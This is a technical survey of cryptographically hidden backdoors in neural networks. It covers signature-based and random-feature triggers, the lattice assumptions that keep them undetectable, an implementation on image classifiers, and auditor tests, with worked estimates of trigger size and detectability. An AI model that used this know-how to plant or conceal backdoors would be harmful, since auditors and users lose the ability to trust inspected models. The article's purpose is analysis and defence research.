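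Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was a single position, but both stayed at chance when the key was random enough to make the rule as hard to learn as a standard lattice problem. The proof assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later used, so it doesn't cover poison that the attacker has optimised against the key. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to obtain in practice. Still, the result supports a fairly sharp division, in which only someone who can write to the model itself can plant a signature backdoor.

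### What an inspector might see

Goldwasser and colleagues build the signature check from logic gates and translate each gate into artificial neurons. They don't try to hide the resulting circuit, so an auditor who reads the weights could spot it and reject the model.

The circuit doesn't have to make the network much deeper, though. The signer can include every step of the verification calculation in the signature, so the network only has to check in parallel that each small step is correct. This adds at most a constant number of layers, although the longer signature makes the trigger larger. With certain lattice-based signatures, the check takes only four layers, so a classifier that already has four or more gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think these networks look more like naturally trained ones, but they have no proof that an auditor would be fooled. Scrambling the entire network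 might hide the check, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the known technique far from practical.

The proof covers inputs that are strings of 0s and 1s. Goldwasser and colleagues say that it extends easily to real numbers, for instance by using the sign of each entry as a bit. That works if the network can round perfectly, but ReLU units can't, because their output changes continuously with their input. Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography* shows how much information can leak from a network as a result.

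A single ReLU unit can check a three-bit password by computing x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 and replacing negative results with 0. If the inputs must be bits, it outputs 1 for the password 1, 0, 1 and 0 for everything else, so an attacker has to guess. An attacker who can submit any numbers needs only three queries, each adding 3 to a different entry of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and the password has a 1 wherever the output is positive. For a password of 100 bits, the same method with a larger addition takes 100 queries instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

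A signature scheme that is secure on bits may therefore be insecure when run inside a neural network, because someone might find a "signature" made of fractions that the network accepts. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in the published paper of the same name, repair this by having the network push each entry towards 0 or 1 with a steep step, while a second set of units forces the output to 0 if any entry falls in the ambiguous middle range. Shamir explains that any fractional signature that passed this check would yield an ordinary forged signature made of bits. The repair adds a constant number of layers, and extra units in proportion to the length of the input and output.

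That proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered the full secret key from a protected network running AES-128, a version of a widely used encryption standard, with 128 chosen queries. The attack uses a value that the network fails to round to 0 or 1, and such a value exists in all four number formats they tested. They block the attack by limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step, but it remains an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure on a real computer. The attack doesn't carry over directly to a signature check, which contains no secret key to recover. But it does show that the theorem in the 2022 paper doesn't yet amount to a guarantee about an actual ReLU network.

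### How large is the trigger?

Goldwasser and colleagues say that a trigger changes about d^ε entries, where ε can be any small positive number, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that the number of entries a trigger changes could also be a power of log d.

These statements describe what happens as inputs grow. The following comparison, for binary inputs, is the author's calculation. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, so a trigger changes up to 513 entries, including y.

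| Input | Entries, d | √d | Entries changed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as a CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 | 513 |
| As long as an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 513 |
| A longer input | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 513 |

The trigger is larger than √d for the first two inputs and smaller for the third. It equals √d when d is about 263,000, the number of entries in a colour image just under 300 pixels square. Signatures in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, have 19,360 bits, so the input would need about 375 million entries for the trigger to equal √d.

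The comparison ignores constants, which matter at these sizes. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of random 150,528-bit strings, the formula of Diochnos and colleagues implies that half of all strings are within 454 flips of an error and 99% are within 908. A trigger flips up to 513 bits, which is between those two figures. It typically flips only around 257, because about half of the bits it overwrites already have the right value. The trigger therefore has an advantage over natural adversarial examples when inputs are long enough, but its advantage for ordinary photographs is doubtful.

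The exponent can also be misleading. If we set ε = 0.1 for an input of 150,528 entries, d^ε is about 3, and anyone could guess a 3-bit signature. A 512-bit signature corresponds to an ε of about 0.52, slightly more than the exponent of 0.5 in √d.

For a defence, however, the size of each change may matter more than the number of changed entries. Flipping a binary entry moves it across its full range, so the trigger lies far outside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 for which trainers usually make image classifiers robust. A key holder can stay inside that ball by hiding the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. These values range from 0 to 255, and flipping the lowest bit changes a value by only 1. The message to be signed is then the rest of the image.

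By the author's calculation, this moves each entry by at most 1/255, an eighth of the defended radius. The l2 length of the whole change is at most √513/255, or about 0.09, which is also within the usual l2 ball of radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 entries, more than enough for the 513 bits. A robustly trained classifier with this check added would therefore have an adversarial example well inside the ball around every image, and the robust training would not prevent this.

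However, the trigger works only if the image reaches the classifier with its lowest bits intact, and resizing the image or saving it in a compressed format such as JPEG would usually destroy them. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes, which use redundant data to repair damaged bits, can make the trigger less fragile.

### A working version from 2025

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor of this kind for image classifiers. They connected a separate verification program to a ResNet, a standard image network, without changing the network's weights. The key holder writes a short message and its signature into the lowest bits of certain pixels. A decoder reads those pixels from every image, and if the signature is valid, the program swaps the network's scores so that a wrong class scores highest.

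They measured accuracy on images with no trigger, with a trigger in the wrong place, and with a trigger in the right place.

| Dataset | Signature scheme | No trigger | Trigger misplaced | Trigger in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The misplaced triggers had almost no effect, and Ngo and colleagues report that a single wrong pixel disables the backdoor. They didn't try Dilithium2 on CIFAR-10 because its signatures are too long for such small images.

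The experiment confirms that the attack works on ordinary photographs, but it tests a weaker design than the one in the theorem. The signature covers a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, but not the image itself. As the algorithm is described, someone who obtained one triggered image could copy the relevant pixel bits into another image, and the signature would still be valid. Ngo and colleagues cite the 2022 proof to claim that the backdoor is non-replicable, but that proof relies on the signature covering the rest of the input.

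The model's slowness could also reveal the backdoor, because the decoder has to examine every image even if nobody ever uses the trigger. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, decoding the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest network. The ratio was lower for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce it. Black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not the time it takes to produce them. A user who received the complete system could see the extra program, so this version mainly suits a provider who keeps the model on its own servers.

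Ngo and colleagues also used the same kind of check to protect a model's owner. In one test, the owner prepared 100 images with deliberately wrong labels as a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. The model gave all 100 of those labels when it received valid signatures. Without them, it gave 14% of those labels on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. In another test, the model answered properly only for users with a valid key, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.26% to 9.91% for everyone else. Both uses assume that outsiders can only query the model, because a thief who had copied its files could remove the check.

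### Signatures as a defence

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used digital signatures to make adversarial examples computationally infeasible to find, before anyone had used signatures to create them. They wanted a classifier whose robustness, like the security of most encryption, holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

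Suppose a classifier h is wrong on 5% of inputs, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could fool it on 60% of inputs by flipping b bits. Garg and colleagues change the task so that every input x comes with a signature of x and the verification key for that signature, using a fresh pair of keys for each input. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and a special symbol to signal tampering if it is not. The attacker succeeds only if the classifier returns a wrong label.

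Changing x alone makes the signature invalid, and signing the changed x would require a forgery. The input stores the verification key in an error-correcting code to stop the attacker from substituting their own key and signing with that. Replacing the key would mean changing a sizeable fraction of the encoded bits, more than the attacker is allowed to flip. Efficient attackers therefore succeed on at most 5% of inputs, plus a negligible fraction. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying them all, and still succeeds on at least 60% of inputs when allowed b flips plus one for each bit of the signature. Making the signature very short compared with the input requires assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse, which is a stronger assumption than the backdoor needs.

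A classifier for traffic signs can't decline to answer, so Garg and colleagues also construct a task with a classifier that always returns a label. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time, which with two labels makes its answers no better than guessing. Conversely, they prove that if efficient and unlimited attackers differ noticeably in how often they fool a classifier, and the inputs are easy to sample, then some problems must be hard to solve even on average.

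The tasks are artificial, since the data source has to sign every input. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the same idea could help with image classification. Like the backdoored classifier, theirs has adversarial examples that no outsider can find efficiently. Their scheme uses signatures to detect tampering, since every honest input has a valid one, whereas the backdoor gives control to the key holder, who can add a valid signature to inputs that normally lack one.

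The defence also fails against anyone who kept the signing keys, because they could alter an input, sign the altered version, and exploit all of h's original weaknesses. A bank that bought such a classifier would be protected from its customers, but not from a provider who generated the keys and saved a copy.

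## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who reads every weight?

A backdoor can be hidden from someone who reads every weight in at least one simple kind of network, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws. This adds nothing to the network, whereas the signature backdoor adds a circuit that an auditor might spot.

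### Learning over random features

The algorithm uses random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with a single hidden layer of m units, called features. Each feature has its own list of weights, g, with one weight for each of the d entries of the input, and one extra number, b. The algorithm draws every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, draws b evenly between 0 and 1, and never adjusts either of them. The value of the feature on an input x is:

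φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product of g and x, the sum of each input entry times its weight. The number in the inner brackets can be read as a number of turns around a circle. Adding whole turns doesn't change the cosine, so 0.1 turns and 3.1 turns both give 0.809. Adding a half turn reverses its sign, so 0.6 turns give −0.809.

The trainer fits only the last layer to the data, using any method for training a linear classifier. This layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called the score, and outputs the score's sign. Although the first layer is random, the network can learn complicated boundaries. With enough features, it does about as well as a standard method that labels an input by its similarity to the training examples.

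### Reversing every feature at once

The malicious trainer first picks a secret vector s, which is the backdoor key. They then draw each feature's weights from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨g, s⟩ is always very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds s to the input:

φ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, s⟩)

If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s rotates the feature by three and a half turns. The three whole turns have no effect and the half turn reverses the sign, so φ(x + s) = −φ(x). Adding s also reverses the sign of all the other features, whatever the input. The table shows a network with three features and last-layer weights of 0.6, −0.64 and 0.48.

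| Feature | Turns before | Value before | ⟨g, s⟩ | Turns after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.809 | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.809 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.309 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.5 | 1.45 | −0.951 |

The score goes from 1.14 to −1.14, and the answer flips. This depends on the last layer having no constant term. If the network added a constant c to the score, the trigger would flip the answer only when the absolute value of the features' contribution was greater than that of c.

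(In the pseudocode for the backdoored features, b stands outside the factor of 2π. This seems to be a misprint, because the proof uses the formula above.)

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper covers every data distribution. For any whole number c the trainer chooses, the trigger changes at most d^(1/c) entries of the input and has an l2 length of 2d^(1/2c). The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the lattice assumption holds. The auditor may see the weights and the training data. The trainer can also hand over the random numbers, since these are just the first-layer weights and the values of b.

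The inner products are only close to half an odd number, so the theorem needs an assumption about the last layer. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.501 instead of 3.5, the first feature in the table becomes −0.805 instead of −0.809. Over m features, such errors can shift the score by roughly √m times the largest error, enough to stop the answer from flipping if the score was almost zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the last layer's weights have length 1 and that the score of every valid input has an absolute value of at least 1/mᵃ, for some fixed a. If only some inputs satisfy this, the backdoor still works on those. They call the assumption ironic, because anybody can attack inputs very near the boundary by ordinary means.

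The trainer can make the inner products accurate to within 1/dᵇ for any fixed b, so the errors can always be smaller than the score. The proof takes b larger than a + 10, which isn't quite enough for very wide networks. For example, if a = 10 and m = d³, b has to exceed 31.5. But a larger b fixes the proof, because m is at most a fixed power of d.

### Why the weights look innocent

If we plot each feature's weights as a point in space, the honest algorithm produces a round cloud, while the tampered one produces a cloud of thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. An auditor who knew the direction of s could compute ⟨g, s⟩ for each feature and see at once that the results cluster around half-odd numbers.

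The layers are very hard to see without knowing the direction. If s has 400 nonzero entries, its length is 40 and the layers are 1/40 apart, in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. A direction that is off by a couple of degrees blurs them together. Even an auditor who knows which 400 entries to look at would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ directions to try at that precision. (These figures are the author's calculation.) The cloud's average and spread are also practically the same as an honest cloud's in every direction, so detectors that look for directions of unusual spread find nothing, although they work against many backdoors from poisoned data.

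Cleverer methods than exhaustive search might exist, so the proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of n random numbers from the bell curve and z is a number between 0 and 1. In one case, z is also random. In the other, there is a secret vector, and z is the fractional part of its inner product with y, plus a little noise. The solver has to tell the two cases apart.

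Anyone with an auditor that recognises backdoored networks could use it to solve CLWE:

1. Keep only the pairs whose z is very close to 1/2. If z is random, the remaining y vectors still form a round cloud. If there is a secret, they lie in layers, because their inner products with the secret are close to half-odd numbers.
2. Pick n positions at random in a list of d entries. For each y, put its n numbers in those positions and fill the others with fresh random numbers.
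3. Use these lists as the first-layer weights, and run the rest of the training algorithm on the data.
4. Give the finished classifier to the auditor.

The classifier is honestly trained in the first case and backdoored in the second, so an auditor who does better than chance at telling them apart also does better than chance at CLWE. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that CLWE is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. An efficient auditor would therefore give an efficient algorithm for this lattice problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

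Before that proof, other researchers had shown that methods which learn only from averages over the data need more than polynomially many steps on closely related problems. This was evidence that the usual statistical tests would fail.

### How small is the trigger really?

Step 2 makes the trigger sparse, because s is zero outside the n chosen positions. But n is also the dimension of the problem that protects the secret, so a smaller trigger makes that problem easier to solve. The table shows this trade-off for an input with 150,528 entries, the same number as an ImageNet photograph.

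| c | Entries changed, and dimension of the hidden problem | l2 length of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 776 |
| 2 | 388 | 39 |
| 3 | 53 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 |

The theorem guarantees security only as d grows, so it doesn't establish whether 20 or 53 dimensions would be enough. They probably wouldn't be, since ordinary computers can solve lattice problems in so few dimensions.

The l2 lengths are also large. A typical changed entry moves by about 2, twice the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. Because the bank could measure its inputs in other units, it is fairer to compare the lengths with the size of change that disturbs the features anyway. By the author's calculation, a change of length r in a direction chosen without looking at the weights leaves a correlation of e^(−2π²r²) between the old and new feature values. This correlation is 0.82 for r = 0.1, but only 0.007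 for r = 0.5.

So any random change of length 1/2 practically scrambles the features of an honest network, and should flip its answer about half the time. If an outsider tried ten such changes, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. The change can even be confined to a single entry. A trigger of length 39 is nearly 80 times as long, and measuring the inputs in different units doesn't alter that ratio. This fits the observation by Bogdanov and colleagues that outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples in these networks than the key provides. It also makes the claim that triggers are far smaller than natural adversarial perturbations hard to accept for this construction.

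### Can a robust last layer help?

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any way of training the last layer, including the certified methods for linear classifiers developed by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Wong and Kolter. They present this as a sign that the backdoor gets past a defence against adversarial examples, but the trigger changes the features far more than any such method can handle.

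The m feature values form a vector, Φ(x). The last layer's boundary consists of all feature vectors with a score of zero. It passes through the origin, so the distance from Φ(x) to the boundary is at most the length of Φ(x). The trigger moves Φ(x) to −Φ(x), a distance of twice that length. No training method can therefore produce a margin as large as this move, whichever norm it uses. In the example with three features, Φ(x) has a length of 1.29 and is 1.14 from the boundary, and the trigger moves it by 2.57.

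A margin in feature space does protect against some changes to the input, because a small enough change to the input can't move the features far. But this protection is weak. Each feature can turn quickly as the input changes, so the simplest way of converting one margin into the other certifies an l2 radius of at most about 0.11, even with the largest possible margin. (This is again the author's calculation, for a typical input and a network with many more features than input entries.)

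Goldwasser and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that networks with random hidden layers resist attacks better than networks trained in the standard way, though they acknowledge that these networks still have natural adversarial examples. A network can be more robust than an ordinary one without being very robust, and nobody has shown that honest random-feature networks withstand changes to the input as large as the trigger.

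### A version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It relies on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random vectors is round or slightly stretched in one secret direction with only a few nonzero entries.

The malicious trainer draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution stretched along a secret direction. When the key holder adds a multiple of that direction to the input, the numbers reaching the ReLU units vary more than they would in an honest network. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into 0 and keeps positive ones, so more variation raises its average output. If the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, the average output is about 0.4 times their standard deviation. This lets the key holder push the network's output up, whereas the cosine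 trigger reverses it.

An auditor who could recognise these weights could solve sparse PCA. Berthet and Rigollet showed in 2013 that a method for solving sparse PCA could also solve the planted clique problem, which is to tell whether someone has altered a random network of acquaintances by picking a group and making everyone in it know everyone else. In a random network of a million people where each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2, the largest such group that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members. The known efficient methods can detect a planted group only when it has about 1,000 members or more, which is the square root of the number of people in the network.

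Both versions have only one hidden layer, and its random weights stay fixed during training. In most networks, training adjusts every layer, so a backdoor in the initial random numbers might not last. Making the trainer prove that the algorithm ran correctly would not protect a client unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

### One-way functions and planted clique in 2026

The signature backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist. This is the weakest of the three assumptions, because each of the other two implies it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

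The theorem holds as long as at least one secure signature scheme exists, so breaking one scheme doesn't refute it. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an attack, found with its Claude Mythos Preview model, on a signature scheme called HAWK, then a candidate for standardisation in the United States. The attack is specific to HAWK, and for the smallest version it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret signing key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A trainer who had built a backdoor with that version could lose control of it, because anyone who recovered the key could make triggers.

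Planted clique has always been easier to attack than the lattice problems. A simple search through all groups slightly larger than those that arise by chance detects a planted clique among n people in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The conjecture is only that no polynomial-time method exists, and the 2026 results on lattices don't bear on it. Still, a trainer who relied on it would need a larger network for the same security than if the best attack took exponential time.

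### Unstructured lattices

The cosine backdoor relies on the assumption that, in an arbitrary lattice, it is hard to find a vector whose length is within some factor of the shortest vector's. In the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (August 2026), the cryptographer Chris Peikert explains that cryptography uses factors of roughly n to n², where n is the lattice's dimension, while the best polynomial-time algorithms reach only factors close to 2ⁿ.

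Several results from August 2026 concern this gap. OpenAI proved that a related problem, finding the lattice point closest to a given target, is NP-hard even if the answer may be off by a factor of n^(1/400). The previous record had stood for more than 20 years, and its factor grew more slowly than any fixed power of n. Within days, other people using AI models had raised OpenAI's exponent to anything below 1/2. Peikert finds the result reassuring but stresses that it offers no formal support for cryptography, which works with larger factors. The exponent can't be raised much further, because NP-hardness at a factor of √n would overturn widely held beliefs in complexity theory. The assumption behind the backdoor could therefore be false even if P is not equal to NP.

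Three other papers from that period reduced the proven time for finding the exact shortest vector from about 2ⁿ to about 2^(0.7n). Peikert sees no effect on security estimates, since faster methods without proofs already existed. A claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem was more alarming because it would have broken unstructured lattices too, but according to the episode's notes, it appears not to work.

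*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives a faster classical algorithm for some versions of Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem on which CLWE is modelled. In LWE, the solver sees noisy inner products with a secret vector of length n, computed modulo a whole number. Hu's algorithm takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, ignoring constants. It works when the modulus is polynomial in n and the noise grows more slowly than any power of n, or when the noise is polynomial and the modulus is larger than polynomial, but not when both are polynomial. The speedup is also slight at practical sizes, because ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million.

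### What the four papers of 30 November 2026 change

An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the results in four papers on lattices that the company released on 30 November. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper contains a quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The attack works on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity.

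Cryptographers use structured lattices because they make keys smaller and calculations faster. A key in an unstructured scheme may contain a whole table of unrelated random numbers, while a structured scheme generates the table from a short list. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure, and that analysts had assumed structured lattices are as hard to break as generic ones of the same size. The new attack shows that this assumption fails against quantum computers for one important family of structured lattices, when the lattices are extremely large.

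The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several of its members received the results two weeks before publication. These lattices consist of a fixed number of blocks, each of size n, and the attack takes about n^(log n) steps as the blocks grow, which is quasi-polynomial, like the search for a planted clique. The American encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong to the same family, but they use blocks of size 256 and add more blocks for higher security. Even for their smallest versions, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. CIRG expects improvements in the near future, but considers it an open question whether they will ever threaten the standards.

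Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that some of the other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on these lattices, and regards this as meaningful evidence that such cryptography is secure against quantum computers. The cosine backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, so the attack doesn't expose it, and the release as a whole slightly strengthens the case that the backdoor would stay hidden.

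The results matter more for a trainer who uses structured lattices to save space. Ngo and colleagues based one version of their signature backdoor on Dilithium, which has been standardised as ML-DSA. The new attack currently needs too much computation to break that version. But an auditor can keep a model's files and test them again whenever a better algorithm appears, so the trainer depends on the problem staying hard for as long as anybody keeps the model.

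### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes exponential time in the worst case. This could matter for backdoors because solvers can translate most cryptographic problems into 3-SAT. But the backdoor theorems assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm can be much faster than exponential time and still much slower than polynomial time, as the following table shows (ignoring constants).

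| Growth in running time | Steps for n = 512 | Steps for n = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial: n³ | 2²⁷ | 2⁴⁸ |
| Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | 2⁸¹ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Slightly subexponential: 2^(n/√log₂ n) | 2¹⁷¹ | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ |
| Exponential: 2ⁿ | 2⁵¹² | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

An algorithm that is eventually faster than every exponential one, such as the one in the third row, would be enough to refute the hypothesis. But an auditor whose best test takes that long is not efficient in the sense that the definition of undetectability requires.

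Translating a problem into 3-SAT can also cancel the speedup from a subexponential algorithm. If a secret has n bits but describing the calculation that uses it takes n² variables, an algorithm that is slightly subexponential in n² can easily be slower than trying all 2ⁿ secrets. A straightforward description of unstructured LWE has this problem because it must include a table of about n² unrelated numbers. Structured lattices allow a much shorter description, so they are the natural first target.

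Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive such an attack from the October results. In the basic version, the secret consists of 0s and 1s and the noise takes one of W known values. The running time is 2 to the power of about N/√log N, where N measures the length of the description. With a single sample and W = 8, N is about 5n. Smart calculates, again ignoring constants, that this is faster than trying every secret only once n exceeds about 6.7 million. Including the constants makes the attack slower, and Smart rules out any concrete size at which it would be faster than trying every secret. Smart also discusses extending the attack to unstructured LWE and general lattice problems.

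The refutation does affect assumptions that require exponential hardness. The very short signatures in Garg and colleagues' defence require one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse. The refutation rules out such functions when their circuits are proportional in size to the input, because reversing one then amounts to solving a 3-SAT puzzle of proportional size. Functions with larger circuits could still take exponential time to reverse. The backdoor constructions don't need exponential hardness, but a trainer choosing a key length for a real model would have to account for any faster attack.

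## Do hidden backdoors extend to deep networks?

A hidden backdoor is only worth planting if the key lets its holder do something that other people can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage with a ratio called backdoor strength, which compares what the key holder can do with what any efficient attacker can do without the key. For ordinary adversarial examples, the ratio would be the size of the smallest change an outsider can find, divided by the size of the change the key holder needs. A strength of 100 means that outsiders need changes 100 times as large as the key holder's, while a strength below 1 means that they can use smaller changes than the key holder.

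The cosine backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues. The paper gives no exact figure, but the lengths worked out earlier suggest around 1/80, or 0.01, because the trigger for an image-sized input was nearly 80 times as long as a random change that flips the answer about half the time.

This doesn't affect the theorem about hiding, since an auditor still can't tell the backdoored network from an honest one. But it makes the backdoor much less important, because the key gives its holder little more than convenience. The holder's trigger works on every input at the first attempt, while an outsider may have to try a few random changes and check each one. A bank would be about as exposed if it used a network from an honest provider.

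The signature backdoor gives its holder real power when the underlying classifier is robust, but an auditor who reads the weights could spot it, so neither construction is both powerful and well hidden.

### Planting a collision

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to achieve both, in networks of any depth, but for a different kind of failure. Their key doesn't flip an answer. It finds two different inputs for which the model's outputs are almost identical, which is known as a collision. The network has to meet three conditions:

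- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The table has n columns, one for each entry of the input, and a much smaller number of rows, m. Training never changes it.
- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz. If two first-layer outputs are a distance r apart, the final outputs are at least αr and at most βr apart, for some fixed positive numbers α and β.
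- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition involves random compression, a common way to shrink data that roughly preserves the distances between data points. The second condition is more restrictive. It excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of turning them into 0. It also excludes any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer gives the same output for some different inputs. A classifier with ten classes usually ends in a layer like that. The theorem therefore suits networks that produce a label less well than networks that produce an embedding, a long list of numbers describing the input.

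The malicious trainer picks a secret vector z, a random list of n entries that are each +1 or −1, and draws the first layer so that every row has an inner product with z of almost zero. Suppose z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and an honest draw gives the row (1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9). The inner product is 2.8. Subtracting 0.7 times z from the row leaves (0.5, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2), whose inner product with z is 0. The correction is large here because there are only four entries. With 10,000 entries, the inner product is typically around 100, so each weight moves by only about 0.01, compared with a standard deviation of 1. (The actual construction leaves a tiny random remainder instead of exactly 0.)

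To use the backdoor, the key holder adds z to any input. The first layer's output barely changes, and the rest of the network can magnify the difference by a factor of at most β.

Rough figures, ignoring constants, show how much the key helps. With n = 10,000 and m = 500, an outsider who changes one pixel by 1 moves each of the 500 first-layer outputs by about 1. Under a standard assumption about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can find any allowed change that moves all the outputs by much less than that. The key holder can change all 10,000 pixels by 1 without moving any output by more than about 0.0001. The lower limit, α, extends this protection to the whole network. Without it, outsiders might find collisions in the later layers, where the lattice assumption doesn't apply.

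### How well hidden, and how strong?

Theorem 7 of the paper bounds both quantities. For hiding, it bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any auditor can have, even with unlimited computing power. This distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. In this respect the guarantee is stronger than the 2022 guarantees, which an auditor could defeat by trying every key.

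The distance is above zero because honest tables differ in how many sign vectors they nearly cancel, and the planting procedure produces each table with a probability proportional to that number. If the number were the same for every table, planted and honest tables would have the same distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies only slightly when m is much smaller than n.

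With n = 10,000 and m = 500, √(m/n) is about 0.22, which is far from perfect hiding. They also describe an efficient test that adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights and does about as well as the bound allows. In a table of this size with no backdoor, the total averages 5,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,160. Planting z lowers the total by about 500, because each row loses its component in the direction of z. By the author's calculation, this gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.06, which is slight for a single model. But if a provider planted fresh backdoors in 1,000 models, the combined total would be about five standard deviations too low.

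Hiding the backdoor much better requires far stronger compression. Reducing √(m/n) to 0.01 takes 10,000 input entries for every first-layer output. The value can't fall below 1/√n, so the advantage is never negligible in the cryptographic sense.

For strength, the theorem gives a lower bound of roughly:

2^(n/m) / √(nm) × α^d / γ^(d−1)

Here α is the slope of the leaky units for negative numbers, d is the number of layers, and γ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch their inputs (1 is perfectly even). The table applies this formula to inputs with 10,000 entries, with α = 0.01 and γ = 1. The calculation is the author's and ignores constants.

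| First-layer outputs, m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) | Most layers for which the bound exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.22 | 470 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10²⁷ | 13 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 10¹⁴⁸ | 73 |

With 500 outputs, the theorem does not guarantee a useful strength even for a two-layer network. Stronger compression improves both hiding and strength, but it passes less information to the later layers. The real strength may be much greater than the bound, which covers the worst case, where every leaky unit shrinks its input a hundredfold.

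### A failure that the robust loss never measures

The robust loss rises when a small change to the input produces a wrong answer. But in a collision, a large change to the input barely changes the output. The key holder can also add a multiple of z. In the example with 500 outputs, adding 50z changes every pixel by 50 but changes the first-layer outputs by no more than about 0.005. Robust training doesn't penalize this and, if anything, rewards a network for not reacting to changes.

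The backdoor doesn't invalidate a certificate against ordinary adversarial examples either. The first layer's weights and the limit β together cap how far a small change to the input can move the output, whether or not someone has planted z. So the trainer isn't passing off a fragile network as a robust one, and the backdoor doesn't meet the 2022 definition, which requires the answer to flip.

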